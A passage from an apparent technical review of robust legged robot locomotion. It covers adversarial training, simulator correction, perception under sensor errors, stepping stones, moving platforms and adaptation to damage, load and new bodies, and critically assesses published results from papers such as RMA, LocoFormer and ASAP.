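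In practice, the adversary is a second network. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained one to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid fall. It can distort the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, joint commands and motor torques, within the same limits as the random disturbances in ordinary domain randomisation. It earns reward when the robot tilts, spins or falls. The adversary and the robot's control network take turns training, so each improves against the other. This departs slightly from the formula, because the adversary has its own reward instead of simply minimising the robot's. Zhang and colleagues argue that simply minimising the robot's reward tends to produce weak adversaries.

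Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that the timing of attacks matters. A policy that trains under constant attack detects the ongoing disturbance and becomes defensive. At higher attack strengths, such policies did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation. The researchers therefore penalised the adversary for each attack, and it learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and interfere just as the robot started up a flight of stairs. The penalty needs tuning, because the robot learns little if the adversary hardly ever attacks.

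In simulation, the policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances and in none under targeted attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 97.4% and 95.7%, respectively. The first policy's failures under attack show that ordinary randomisation can leave serious weaknesses, because random sampling seldom hits them. They don't predict how the policy would perform outdoors, where nothing deliberately picks the worst moment to disturb the robot. The 95.7% is weak evidence about other kinds of attack, because the policy was trained against the kind used in the test.

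The hardware results are more persuasive. In 20 trials each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, the adversarially trained G1 succeeded 90 times out of 100 and the one trained with randomisation 64 times. The gap was widest on stairs (17 of 20 against 9 of 20). The adversarially trained robot also completed a 48-second dance, while the other lost its balance and stopped after 26 seconds. None of these tests involved a measured push.

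### A teacher with more information

In the two-floor example, a robot that could recognise the floor would average 9, compared with 6 from shuffling. The simulator has the exact friction value, but the real robot has no sensor for it. The teacher-student method tries to make up for the missing sensor. The teacher is a policy that receives this privileged information in simulation, while the student has only the robot's real sensors and must infer what it can from them.

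In the version by Wu and colleagues, the teacher receives the body's true velocity, the height of the surrounding ground on a 10 cm grid, the contact forces at the feet, and the torques and accelerations of the joints. A network compresses these into a short list of numbers, which the policy uses to choose its actions. The student has to produce a similar list from its gyroscope and joint readings over the last five time steps, a tenth of a second. Those readings contain clues, since a foot that moves further than expected may be slipping, and a leg that stops early has probably hit something.

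Wu and colleagues trace the method to the 2020 ANYmal study, whose robot walked through mud and snow. That study trained the teacher first and then trained the student to copy it. Wu and colleagues train both at once, so the teacher can also adjust to what the student can reproduce. They still found that the student often could not reproduce the teacher's description, so they replaced its single network with several "expert" networks whose outputs another network blends. This raised the score on their own test suite from 0.58 to 0.67.

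A bigger student can't recover information that never reached its sensors. Until a foot touches the ice, the readings are the same as on dry ground, so the student has to use something like the cautious average. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method, applies the same kind of inference to changes that persist while the robot is walking.

A simpler variant gives the privileged information only to the critic. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use any information in the simulator. Poddar and colleagues gave their critic the robot's momentum, the motion of its centre of mass, and the capture point. They also rewarded the policy for keeping the capture point within the area of the feet. Training therefore used the physics of the pendulum model, while the policy received only ordinary sensor readings. When they removed the extra critic inputs, the capture-point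 reward and the curriculum all at once, the simulated robot never got off the floor. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which of the three mattered.

### What simulators get wrong

The equation behind whole-body control, rearranged, shows where errors can enter:

M q̈ + η = τ + JᵀF

Wrong masses or a misplaced centre of mass cause errors on the left-hand side of the equation of motion. On the right-hand side, the motors may not deliver the torque τ, and the ground may not supply the force F that the simulator predicts. Bao and colleagues suggest identifying the masses first, because two-legged robots amplify small errors in them.

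Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. A real motor follows

L × di/dt = V − R i − kₑ ω, with τ = kₜ i

where i is the current, V the voltage, L and R the inductance and resistance of the windings, ω the speed of the motor, and kₑ and kₜ constants. The current takes time to build up, and a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so less torque is available at high speed. A quick recovery step needs high torque from a fast-moving joint, which is where an idealised motor is most misleading. Bao and colleagues warn that policies trained on ideal motors tend to be too aggressive or badly timed on hardware.

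Delays also make it harder to move a policy to hardware, because sensor readings take time to reach the policy and its commands take time to reach the motors. In the worked pendulum example, an uncorrected capture-point error grows by 16% in 40 ms. A policy trained without these delays also corrects for where the body was rather than where it is, which can cause oscillation.

Contact with the ground is harder to model than the robot itself. According to Bao and colleagues, small errors in stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change contact forces and gait timing enough to destabilise a policy that otherwise works. Real surfaces also change with wear and moisture.

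A simulator gives the robot's exact state, but real sensors are noisy and can't measure some quantities. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, needed a separate filter to estimate how fast the Go1's body was moving. Researchers usually handle noise by adding it to the simulated measurements during training. Poddar and colleagues added noise of up to 0.1 radians to each joint angle and up to 0.5 radians per second to each rotation rate.

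### Correcting the simulator

The traditional remedy is system identification, which means measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator's parameters until the two agree. For comparison with their own method, Gao and colleagues replayed recorded movements with different values for the body's mass, its centre of mass and the gains of 23 joints, and kept the values that fitted best. System identification can only correct errors that the chosen parameters can express, so adjusting the mass, for example, cannot fix an error caused by an omitted linkage.

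A learned motor model can reproduce a motor's behavior without anyone having to list its causes. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network on recordings of ANYmal's motors to predict torque from commands, which accounts for the joint's controller, communication delays, spring and friction together. The network takes up about half the simulator's running time. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz built a similar network for the Go1 and report significant problems on the real robot before they added it. However, this approach needs torque data, and Gao and colleagues point out that many popular robots can't measure torque directly.

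Gao and colleagues' own method, ASAP, corrects the whole simulator with data on how the robot moved:

1. The policy runs on the real robot, while motion-capture cameras and the robot's sensors record what happens.
2. The simulator replays the recorded commands, and the simulated robot drifts away from the recording.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a correction network Δ, which alters each command so that the simulated robot stays close to the recording.
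4. The policy trains further in the corrected simulator, with Δ fixed.

In symbols, the corrected simulator computes the next state as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

where f is the original simulator, s the state and a the policy's command. The real robot then runs the retrained policy without Δ. If its motors are weaker than the simulator assumed, for example, Δ weakens the commands in simulation, and the policy learns to work with weaker motors.

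Gao and colleagues first tested ASAP using a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replay, the average position error was 81 mm with no correction, 78 mm with system identification and 38 mm with ASAP. After a quarter of a second, the three errors were almost the same, so the benefit comes from preventing errors from building up.

Real data were much harder to get. Correcting all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded clips, and the movements were so violent that motors overheated and two G1 robots broke. Gao and colleagues settled for correcting the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. This was a sensible choice because the ankle linkage is hard to simulate. On the real robot, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not in the correction data. The hardware test compared the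 corrected policy only with the original, so system identification might have done as well. The errors measure how closely the robot followed a planned movement. A robot that does this more accurately can probably withstand a harder push without falling, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

### Correcting the policy on the robot

Another option is to keep the simulator as it is and continue training on the robot. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) did this with a Go2 wearing human shoes, which change the grip, weight and shape of its feet. They froze the original policy, which has about 190,000 parameters, and trained only 5,560 new parameters added to it. Some of these rescale and shift the policy's internal signals depending on the sensor readings, and the rest apply a fixed correction to the joint commands. All start at values that change nothing, so the robot initially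 performs as well as it did before the additional training.

Training took 30,000 steps, or ten minutes of walking at 50 steps a second. A program chose speed commands that kept the robot inside a 3 by 2 m area. In simulation, shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67% of its barefoot value on average, and the extra training raised it to 93.5%. Both kinds of correction were necessary to reach that speed. The fixed one alone gave 65%, and the sensor-dependent one alone gave 79%. In simulated trials with four more unusual kinds of footwear, including skates, the extra training reduced falls from 55% of trials to 6%, although it rewarded only speed and turning.

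In the one hardware speed test that Tsuruhara and colleagues report, the robot was told to walk backwards at 0.30 m/s. In shoes, it reached 0.10 m/s before the extra training and 0.25 m/s after it. Barefoot with its original policy, it reached only 0.15 m/s, so the training seems to have corrected part of the ordinary sim-to-real gap as well. A larger limitation is that the robot can't reset itself, so a person has to pick it up when it falls. Tsuruhara and colleagues consider the method impractical when falls are frequent. Training on hardware is therefore easiest when the robot already balances fairly well.

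### Predicting which policies will transfer

A high score in the training simulator is a poor predictor of performance on the robot, because a policy can exploit quirks of that simulator. An easy check is to run the policy in another simulator with different contact equations and default settings.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a systematic test called RoboGauge. They train policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and test them in another, MuJoCo, on seven kinds of terrain with several variations of friction, load, delay and sensor noise. For each combination, the program finds the hardest of ten levels at which the robot reaches its goal in more than 80% of attempts. It then scores how well the robot moved at that level, using measures such as speed error, motor power and margin against slipping. The score combines these measures with a geometric mean, so that several good results can't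 mask a very bad one, and gives most weight to the worst moments.

To test whether MuJoCo was closer to reality than Isaac Gym, they tracked a real Go2 with motion-capture cameras on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. On a normalised scale, the measured speed errors differed from MuJoCo's predictions by 0.056 on average and from Isaac Gym's by 0.088. For the measures of motor safety and smoothness, MuJoCo's discrepancy was about a third of Isaac Gym's. The main comparison uses a single policy, which they chose because it had done well in training and badly on the robot. That choice favours any simulator other than the one used for training.

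Their hardware tests offer a second check. They pulled the real robot sideways with 80 to 100 N, 20 times per policy:

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Real pulls survived (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.67 | 18 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 |

CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ are earlier training methods. The four policies rank in the same order in both columns, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. HIM did slightly better than CTS on 15.5 cm tiled stairs, so the prediction was not perfect. Unitree's built-in controller survived five of the pulls. Wu and colleagues don't say how long each pull lasted, so readers can't convert these forces into impulses.

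A failure in the second simulator is a good reason to keep a policy off the robot, but a success is less informative because both simulators can share the same error. The H1-2 policy kept the simulated robot standing stably in both Isaac Lab and MuJoCo without disturbances, yet the real robot developed rapid joint oscillations in three of ten trials. Poddar and colleagues attribute the oscillations to a difference in damping.

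### How large a push trained policies survive

Most of the exact figures for trained policies come from simulation. Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, trained a policy for the G1 that uses the last second of sensor readings, along with the distances from the hands to nearby surfaces. In MuJoCo, Liu pushed the 35 kg robot's torso for 0.1 s from eight directions, with 200 trials at each force. A trial counted as a success if the robot never tilted beyond 45° and was standing stably within ten seconds. The speed changes below follow from the impulse and the robot's mass:

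| Force (N) | Change in speed (m/s) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 100 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 85 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 79 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 68 |
| 300 | 0.86 | 68 |

The earlier worked example also used a 35 kg robot and pushes of 150 N and 300 N. There, an ideal pendulum could absorb the 150 N push through its feet alone. The policy failed 15% of the time at 150 N, although some of Liu's pushes came from directions in which a robot is less stable than when pushed from behind.

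Some of Liu's other numbers are hard to reconcile. In a separate test at 150 N, the success rate under normal conditions is 93.5%, not 85%. It falls to 75.5% with 25% more upper-body mass, but is 99% with extra mass, a slippery floor and a delay combined. Liu suggests that several simultaneous changes help the policy identify its situation, but a difference between the test set-ups seems at least as likely. The robot also recovered from every push when there was a wall nearby, which Liu attributes to learned bracing. But the policy trained on open floor, where the reward for useful hand contact did not apply, and the wall may just have stopped the robot from tilting past 45°. Liu leaves tests on a physical G1 to future work.

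*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), short for "adversarial dynamics priors", tested much larger disturbances on a simulated G1. A planner first generates examples of walking, using a rigid-block model like the one in model predictive control. A discriminator network learns to distinguish these examples from the policy's own motion, and the policy earns extra reward when its motion resembles the examples. An older method called AMP does the same with joint angles and speeds. ADP instead compares physical quantities over eight consecutive steps: the velocity of the centre of mass, the body's angular momentum, the forces on the feet, and which feet are on the ground. The idea is that a push affects these quantities before it affects the robot's posture.

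Lee and colleagues suddenly changed the robot's velocity in one of four directions and measured the largest impulse at which it stayed up in at least 80% of trials. This was 115.5 N·s with ADP, 99.0 N·s with AMP, and 49.5 N·s with neither. They tested in steps of 0.5 m/s, which is 16.5 N·s for this robot, so ADP led AMP by one step. The AMP figure also looks too high, because the success rate they report for AMP at 99 N·s is 73.4%, below the 80% threshold, compared with 91.4% for ADP. ADP's real advantage may therefore be larger than reported. Removing information about which feet were touching the ground reduced ADP's success rate the most, to 30.5%.

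ADP's threshold is about four times the 29 N·s forward limit that the model predictive controller in the previous section reached on a simulated G1, but the tests differ too much for the ratio to mean much. ADP's test suddenly changed the robot's velocity, which moves the whole body at once and doesn't spin it as a shove to the torso would. ADP's robot could also touch the ground with a hand or knee without failing, while the other test ended when anything but a foot touched down. Lee and colleagues also pushed a real G1 by hand, but present this only as a demonstration.

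A robot that can get up after a fall doesn't have to stay upright through every push. In simulation, the H1-2 policy brought the robot to its feet in 93.4% of 10,000 trials that began from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back, and took five seconds on average. In most of the failures, the robot got stuck with its limbs braced against the floor and couldn't rise in time. When Poddar and colleagues pushed the standing robot, its response changed with the force in a way the reward didn't specify. It used its ankles for pushes up to about 100 N, its hips up to 200 N and steps up to 300 N, and caught itself with its hands above that.

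The robot performed worse in the second simulator. It got up every time when it wasn't pushed, but with a 200 N push it recovered in just over half the trials that began standing or squatting. When it started sitting or lying, it recovered in fewer than a quarter of trials once the force exceeded 100 N. Pushes high on the body were the hardest to recover from because they also made the robot rotate.

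The real H1-2 got up in all ten trials with the policy unchanged, though operators stepped in afterwards in the three trials where it developed oscillations. Ten trials are too few to confirm a rate like 93.4%, because a robot with a 75% success rate would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The H1-2 also kept its balance when people pushed it by hand, but nobody measured the pushes.

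## Crossing obstacles and uneven ground

Most of the pushes described so far hit a robot on a flat floor, where its feet landed at the expected height. On stairs, rubble or a forest path, the ground disturbs the robot at every step. A robot can sense the ground by touching it or by looking ahead, and much recent work tries to combine the two.

### Walking by touch

Roboticists call a walking robot blind if it relies on proprioception alone. Such a robot detects a step only when its leg hits the step and stops early. The policy can then react in its next decision.

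Lee and colleagues' 2020 study of the ANYmal robot analysed how it reacts when a step traps its foot. In one case, a front foot hit a step 16.8 cm high, although that foot rises no more than 12.9 cm when walking on flat ground. In such cases, the foot rose as high as 22.5 cm on its next swing and cleared the step. The network that controls the robot receives a history of readings, so the collision still influences it after the foot has come free. Nobody programmed this reflex, and it also worked when an obstacle caught the leg at mid-shin, which a hand-written reflex triggered by foot contact would have missed. Two robots running this policy completed four hour-long missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Two-legged robots can do something similar. *SleepWalking* (2026) cites one that climbed real stairs without vision after training on randomised simulated stairs.

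Different events can produce nearly the same sensor readings. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) describes a policy that makes a robot back away when the ground collapses under it, using proprioception alone. The average rate of needless retreats was at most 10% on every type of terrain. It was highest on downward steps, possibly because stepping down moves the foot and body in much the same way as collapsing ground does.

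A more serious limitation is that a robot relying on touch detects the terrain only when its foot reaches it. If the foot hits a step, it has something to push against while the policy reacts, but over a gap it has no support, and the robot's weight is already moving onto it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. It could cross stepping stones only by luck, because it would have to hit small targets that it had never touched. Even on safe ground it walks cautiously, since it has to feel its way.

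### Mapping the ground ahead

A robot looks ahead with a depth camera or lidar, which measures the distance to thousands of points. Software sorts these points into a grid seen from above and stores a height for each cell. A forward-facing camera can't see the ground under the hind feet, so the robot has to keep the grid in memory and shift it as it walks, using an estimate of its own motion called odometry. The policy receives the nearby heights along with the robot's proprioception. It learns to choose good footholds because bad ones lead to falls in training.

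This height map can be wrong in several ways. The sensor measures the top of tall grass or snow, so the map shows a solid surface where the foot will sink. Water and shiny surfaces can reflect the light away and leave holes in the map. Obstacles hide whatever is behind them. Odometry errors accumulate as drift, which shifts the map relative to the robot. A shift of 8 cm hardly matters on a lawn, but on a beam 19 cm wide, a foot aimed at the centre would land within 2 cm of the edge.

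### Learning when to trust the map

Because of these errors, the most robust walking robots were blind until a team at ETH Zurich found a way to use the map without depending on it. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. It maintains a running summary b′ of what the robot has felt and seen. From this summary it computes a gate α, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the map reaches the policy:

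b = g(b′) + α ⊙ m

Here m is the features extracted from the map, ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, g is a small network, and b is the result that the policy acts on. When α is close to zero, the robot walks almost entirely by touch.

The gate learns without labels that mark maps as right or wrong. The student network imitates a teacher policy that has the true heights, while the simulator corrupts the student's map. The map has ordinary noise in 60% of cases, large offsets like those caused by drift or soft ground in 30%, and nearly meaningless heights in the remaining 10%. To match the teacher, the student has to detect when the map differs from what it senses through its feet.

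Miki and colleagues tested the real robot on soft foam that looked solid, on a transparent block that its sensors missed, and with its sensors covered. It kept walking each time. It also completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. But the robot could detect an error in its map only after a foot touched the ground. Where the map had no information, the policy treated the ground as solid, so the robot could still step off a cliff or miss a stepping stone.

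### Adding uncertainty to the map

Later work from ETH addresses this weakness. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention, which weights each part of the map according to the robot's current posture and motion. This helps the policy focus on the few places where a foot could land.

Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, made the attention depend on the overall shape of the terrain as well. They also gave each cell of the map an uncertainty. A small network looks at each depth frame and predicts every cell's height and the variance σ² of that prediction. A new prediction replaces the stored one with probability

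p = (1/σ²_new) / (1/σ²_new + 1/σ²_old)

A hundred guesses about a hidden patch of ground contain no more information than one, so the method keeps its uncertainty high until the camera gets a clear view. Standard methods would average the guesses and become more confident each time. The method also never counts σ²_new as less than half of σ²_old. This limits p to two thirds and makes a single overconfident frame less likely to spoil the map.

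With this system, ANYmal walked along a 19 cm beam and climbed obstacles 1 m high. When it tripped on loose stepping stones and tilted them, it recovered by bracing with its knees. TRON1, a two-legged robot, balanced on a sprung cart with unlocked wheels. In simulation, removing depth points or replacing them with random ones did not lower the success rate, even at levels beyond those used in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra uncertainty made the robot more careful.

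The simulated robot struggled to climb high obstacles with its upper front camera off. It also tried to climb obstacles it should have walked round, because from the front it could mistake them for the edge of a larger platform.

### Falling back on touch or repairing the image

Other groups feed depth images to the policy without building a map. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged Go2 to ignore its camera completely when the images become unreliable. The teacher policy learns to walk both with and without terrain information. The student policy estimates how uncertain its visual features are, and a gate uses this estimate to pass the features on or replace them with zeros. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, which keeps it from switching rapidly back and forth.

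Wang and colleagues tested the policy in simulation with severely corrupted images on rough ground, slopes and stairs. A version whose teacher had never practised without terrain information failed every trial, even on rough flat ground that a blind robot could have crossed. Adding that practice raised the success rate to 73–96%, depending on the terrain, and adding the uncertainty estimate and gate raised it to 95–100%, so most of the improvement came from the practice. On the real robot, covering the camera, shining a torch into it and waving a mirror in front of it caused no failures. With strong artificial motion blur, the robot succeeded on stairs in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

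A robot that ignores a corrupted camera image loses whatever was still usable in it. *CAP* (2026) describes a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid that repairs the image instead. One network learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one, using earlier frames and the robot's motion, while a second network supplies information from proprioception throughout. When images were heavily corrupted but still partly informative, the policy succeeded in 97.9% of simulated trials. A policy that switched between walking with vision and walking blind averaged 20.1%. It succeeded in 80.6% of trials on stairs but failed every trial on platforms, gaps and hurdles.

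That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the switching policy had trained with only ordinary sensor noise. But this explains only part of CAP's advantage, since CAP still averaged 89.2% when trained without the depth corruption. The tests with complete loss of vision covered only stairs, so they don't show that a robot can cross gaps without seeing them. According to the paper, the network's predictions can also drift away from the real terrain when the images stay bad for long.

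### Stepping stones

Robots usually recover their balance by choosing where to step, as the capture-point controllers described earlier do, but stepping stones leave little choice. Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Walk the PLANC* by putting a planner based on the pendulum model inside reinforcement learning for the G1.

The planner can still choose when to step. If x is the position of the robot's mass relative to its standing foot and v its speed, the planner finds the step time T from

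x₀ cosh(ωT) + (v₀/ω) sinh(ωT) = 0.6 l

where l is the distance to the next stone. The foot lands when the mass has reached a point 60% of the way there. The planner also regulates the orbital energy

E = v² − ω²x²

If E is negative while the mass is behind the foot, the robot is moving too slowly to get past the foot and will fall back. The target is 0.6, which means passing over each foot at about 0.77 m/s. To reach it, the planner adjusts the body's vertical speed just before landing, which changes the momentum the robot carries into the next step.

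During training, the policy earns reward for staying close to the planned motion and for reducing any error quickly enough, as measured by a Lyapunov function. Afterwards, it runs without the planner, using proprioception and a height map 1 m square. Dai and colleagues measured its success in 4,096 simulated environments:

| Stones | No references (%) | Fixed step time (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
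| Level, medium difficulty | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Level, hard | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Varying height, medium | 0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Varying height, hard | 0 | 88 | 97 |

The zeros exaggerate the benefit of the references. Without references, the policy learned only to stand still when it trained on the full course, so Dai and colleagues trained it only on level stones, and it never practised on stones of varying height. The result for hard level stones, 56% without references and 100% with them, is a fairer comparison. Dai and colleagues also built this baseline themselves, because earlier teams had not released the details of theirs.

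Dai and colleagues report that the simulated robot withstood pushes of up to 100 "Nm" for 0.2 s while crossing. Newton-metres measure torque, but if they meant newtons of force, the impulse was up to 20 N·s, enough to change a 35 kg robot's speed by 0.57 m/s. They give no success rate for these pushes. The real G1 also crossed stepping stones, including an irregular course unlike those in training. However, a motion-capture system tracked its position and a prepared model of the course supplied the heights, so the test avoided the mapping errors common outdoors.

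### When the ground itself moves

All of these maps are based on the assumption that the ground stays still. On a ship, bus or aircraft, the surface under the robot moves, and this disturbance continues, unlike a push. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* that Spot, a commercial four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, drifts noticeably on a ship in mild seas even when only stepping in place.

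A braking car can decelerate at up to 4.5 m/s², according to Chang and colleagues. The 35 kg humanoid in the earlier worked example, standing upright and facing forwards, could resist only about 1.7 m/s² by shifting pressure to its toes. Beyond that, it would have to lean back in advance or take a step. A large vessel in heavy seas pitches by about 12° either way over roughly ten seconds, which is slow enough for a robot to anticipate, but the robot still has to compensate for it.

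Moving ground also makes the robot misjudge its own motion. A legged robot usually estimates its speed by assuming that a foot on the ground is stationary and using its joint angles to calculate how its body moves relative to that foot. It combines this estimate with readings from its inertial unit. If the robot stands still on a train accelerating at 1 m/s², its joint angles indicate no movement, but its inertial unit measures the acceleration. A tilt of about 6° could produce the same reading, so the robot may correct a lean that doesn't exist.

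A robot on a moving floor can estimate its motion relative to that floor with the help of a second inertial unit attached to the floor. A later version of this method needs only the robot's own sensors. Chang and colleagues note that most evaluations still take place on treadmills and that the field has no standard benchmark. Light platforms such as small boats add another difficulty because the robot's own steps move them.

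### What geometry misses

Even on solid ground, a perfect height map omits much of what a walking robot needs to know. It gives the same height for a firm rock and a loose one, or for a cardboard box and a concrete block. Frey and colleagues argue that robots now need to recognise what they are stepping on, so that they can anticipate loose stones and branches, limit the forces they exert on their surroundings and respect social norms around people. *Learning to Walk in the Wild from Terrain Semantics* (Yang, 2022) describes an early step towards this at Google, a system that adapts a four-legged robot's gait to the type of terrain as well as its shape.

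Training this ability in simulation is difficult. Colour images take far more computing power than depth images, but Frey and colleagues consider simulating physics the main bottleneck. A simulator can render a realistic-looking bramble, but the policy learns little that is useful unless the bramble also catches the robot's leg as a real one would.

As robots get better at climbing, it becomes more important for them to distinguish fragile obstacles from sturdy ones. ANYmal now puts its knees on obstacles to steady itself. In training, Zhang and colleagues penalise unnecessary contact and forces greater than the robot's weight, but neither penalty depends on what the robot is touching, so it would not learn from this training to treat a glass table differently from a concrete block of the same height.

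## Adapting to damage, load and unfamiliar bodies

A robot's body can change as much as the ground it walks on, for example when a motor jams, a leg breaks or someone straps on a load. Unlike a push, the change persists, so a robot that recovers from the first stumble will stumble again on the next stride unless it walks differently.

No single gait suits every change. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common faults. In joint locking, a broken gear or jammed transmission holds the joint in place. In power loss, the motor produces no torque and the joint swings freely. A robot can lean on a leg with a locked knee, but a leg with a limp knee folds under the weight. A gait that keeps the robot upright with a locked knee could therefore make it fall with a limp one.

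### Comparing commands with motion

The robot can often identify what has changed by comparing the commands sent to its joints with their sensor readings, which would not reveal the change on their own. Because the joint controllers act like springs, an added load makes a joint settle short of its target angle. A jammed joint stays where it is whatever the command, and an unpowered one moves under gravity.

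A single mismatch can be ambiguous. If a robot's knee stops short once, it may have hit a stone, but if it stops at the same angle on every stride, it has probably jammed. The length of a policy's memory therefore limits which changes it can detect.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, built a controller on this idea for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg. They trained it in simulation in two phases. In the first, a network μ compressed 17 physical quantities e, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction, into a summary z of eight numbers. The policy π learned to walk using that summary:

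z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Here x is the sensor readings and a is the joint commands. A real robot has no access to e, so the second phase trained another network to estimate z from the last 50 readings and commands, which cover half a second of motion. During this phase, the simulated robot walked using the network's estimates, which were poor at first, so the training data included plenty of bad walking. On the real robot, the policy runs at 100 Hz and the estimate updates at 10 Hz.

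The summary doesn't have to identify the physical cause, since a heavier load and weaker motors may call for the same response. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimated summary and 76.2% with the true one, compared with 56.5% when all 17 quantities were estimated directly. A policy trained only with domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of trials, and the RMA policy succeeded in 52.1% with adaptation switched off. The fairest measure of what adaptation adds is the rise from 62.4% to 73.5%. Using 52.1% as the baseline would overstate the benefit, because the RMA policy was trained to rely on the summary.

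In load tests of five trials each, the real A1 carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although the training loads stopped at 6 kg. Without the estimate, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but didn't move forward. In another test, the robot crossed oily plastic in 90% of runs with its feet wrapped in plastic. In one recorded run, two of the estimate's eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip. They stayed changed after the robot recovered its rhythm, so the policy still had the information that the floor was slippery.

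In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) had more success estimating physical quantities directly. Their network infers the joints' ranges of motion and the load on the trunk from 0.4 seconds of motion. In simulation, these estimates worked about as well as a hidden summary, possibly because the team varied fewer quantities than Kumar and colleagues did. Engineers can also check the estimates.

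They then tested a real Go2 by restricting its front right leg in software or adding battery packs. These are the successes out of ten trials, converted from their normalised scores:

| Change | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed in half the trials with the heavier load and most of those with the tighter restriction. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of adaptation, because the policy without it received the description of an undamaged Go2, which may be worse than receiving no description.

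### Training on 100,000 bodies

Half a second of memory can be enough for a policy trained for one robot. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the American robotics company Skild AI, wanted one policy that could walk in almost any body without a description of it. For such a policy, a damaged robot is another unfamiliar body. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, ending in feet or wheels. Their joints, dimensions and masses varied, and none exactly matched a commercial robot. The policy has outputs for a large common set of joints, and each robot uses the ones it has.

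Each training episode could contain several trials. If the robot fell, the simulator started a new trial with the same body, and the policy kept its memory of the earlier ones. Training maximised the expected reward over the whole episode:

J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) × R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sums run over the trials i and the time steps t within each trial. R is the reward in state s after action a, γ is the discount on delayed rewards, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in the earlier trials. Since rewards in later trials count too, a movement that reveals something about the body can be worthwhile even if it ends in a fall.

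Discounting continues from one trial to the next, so learning from a fall is less valuable when trials are long. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward five seconds later would count for only 8% of an immediate one. Liu and colleagues started with short trials so that adaptation would develop early, then lengthened them. They also replaced the fixed number of trials with a random amount of practice time before a final trial.

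The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour changes because its input includes a record of what has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, the same term they use when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

### Where the 18 seconds come from

A transformer normally compares each time step with every earlier one, so its computing cost grows with the square of the history's length. LocoFormer uses a variant called Transformer-XL, which divides the history into segments of 128 steps. Each layer of the network can use the current segment and the stored results from the segment before it. Those stored results already contain information from one segment further back, so every added layer extends the reach by a segment. With six layers, the policy can draw on six earlier segments as well as the current one:

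(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

896 steps / 50 steps per second ≈ 18 seconds

This is an upper limit, because the policy has direct access only to about the last five seconds, and older information is available only if the layers preserve it as they pass it along. The policy can't access a fall from 20 seconds ago, but a damaged leg produces new evidence whenever the robot moves it.

### The test on ten unseen robots

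Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots it had not been trained on: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two robots with wheels. Each robot had to move towards a random goal in 1,000 environments with rough ground and widely varied physics. The score is the average distance covered towards the goal, scaled from 0 to 1. The table also shows the scores for TRON1, a biped with no ankle joints, and Spot.

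| Policy | All ten robots | TRON1 | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer, 5 s of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Short memory plus body description | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Specialist for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

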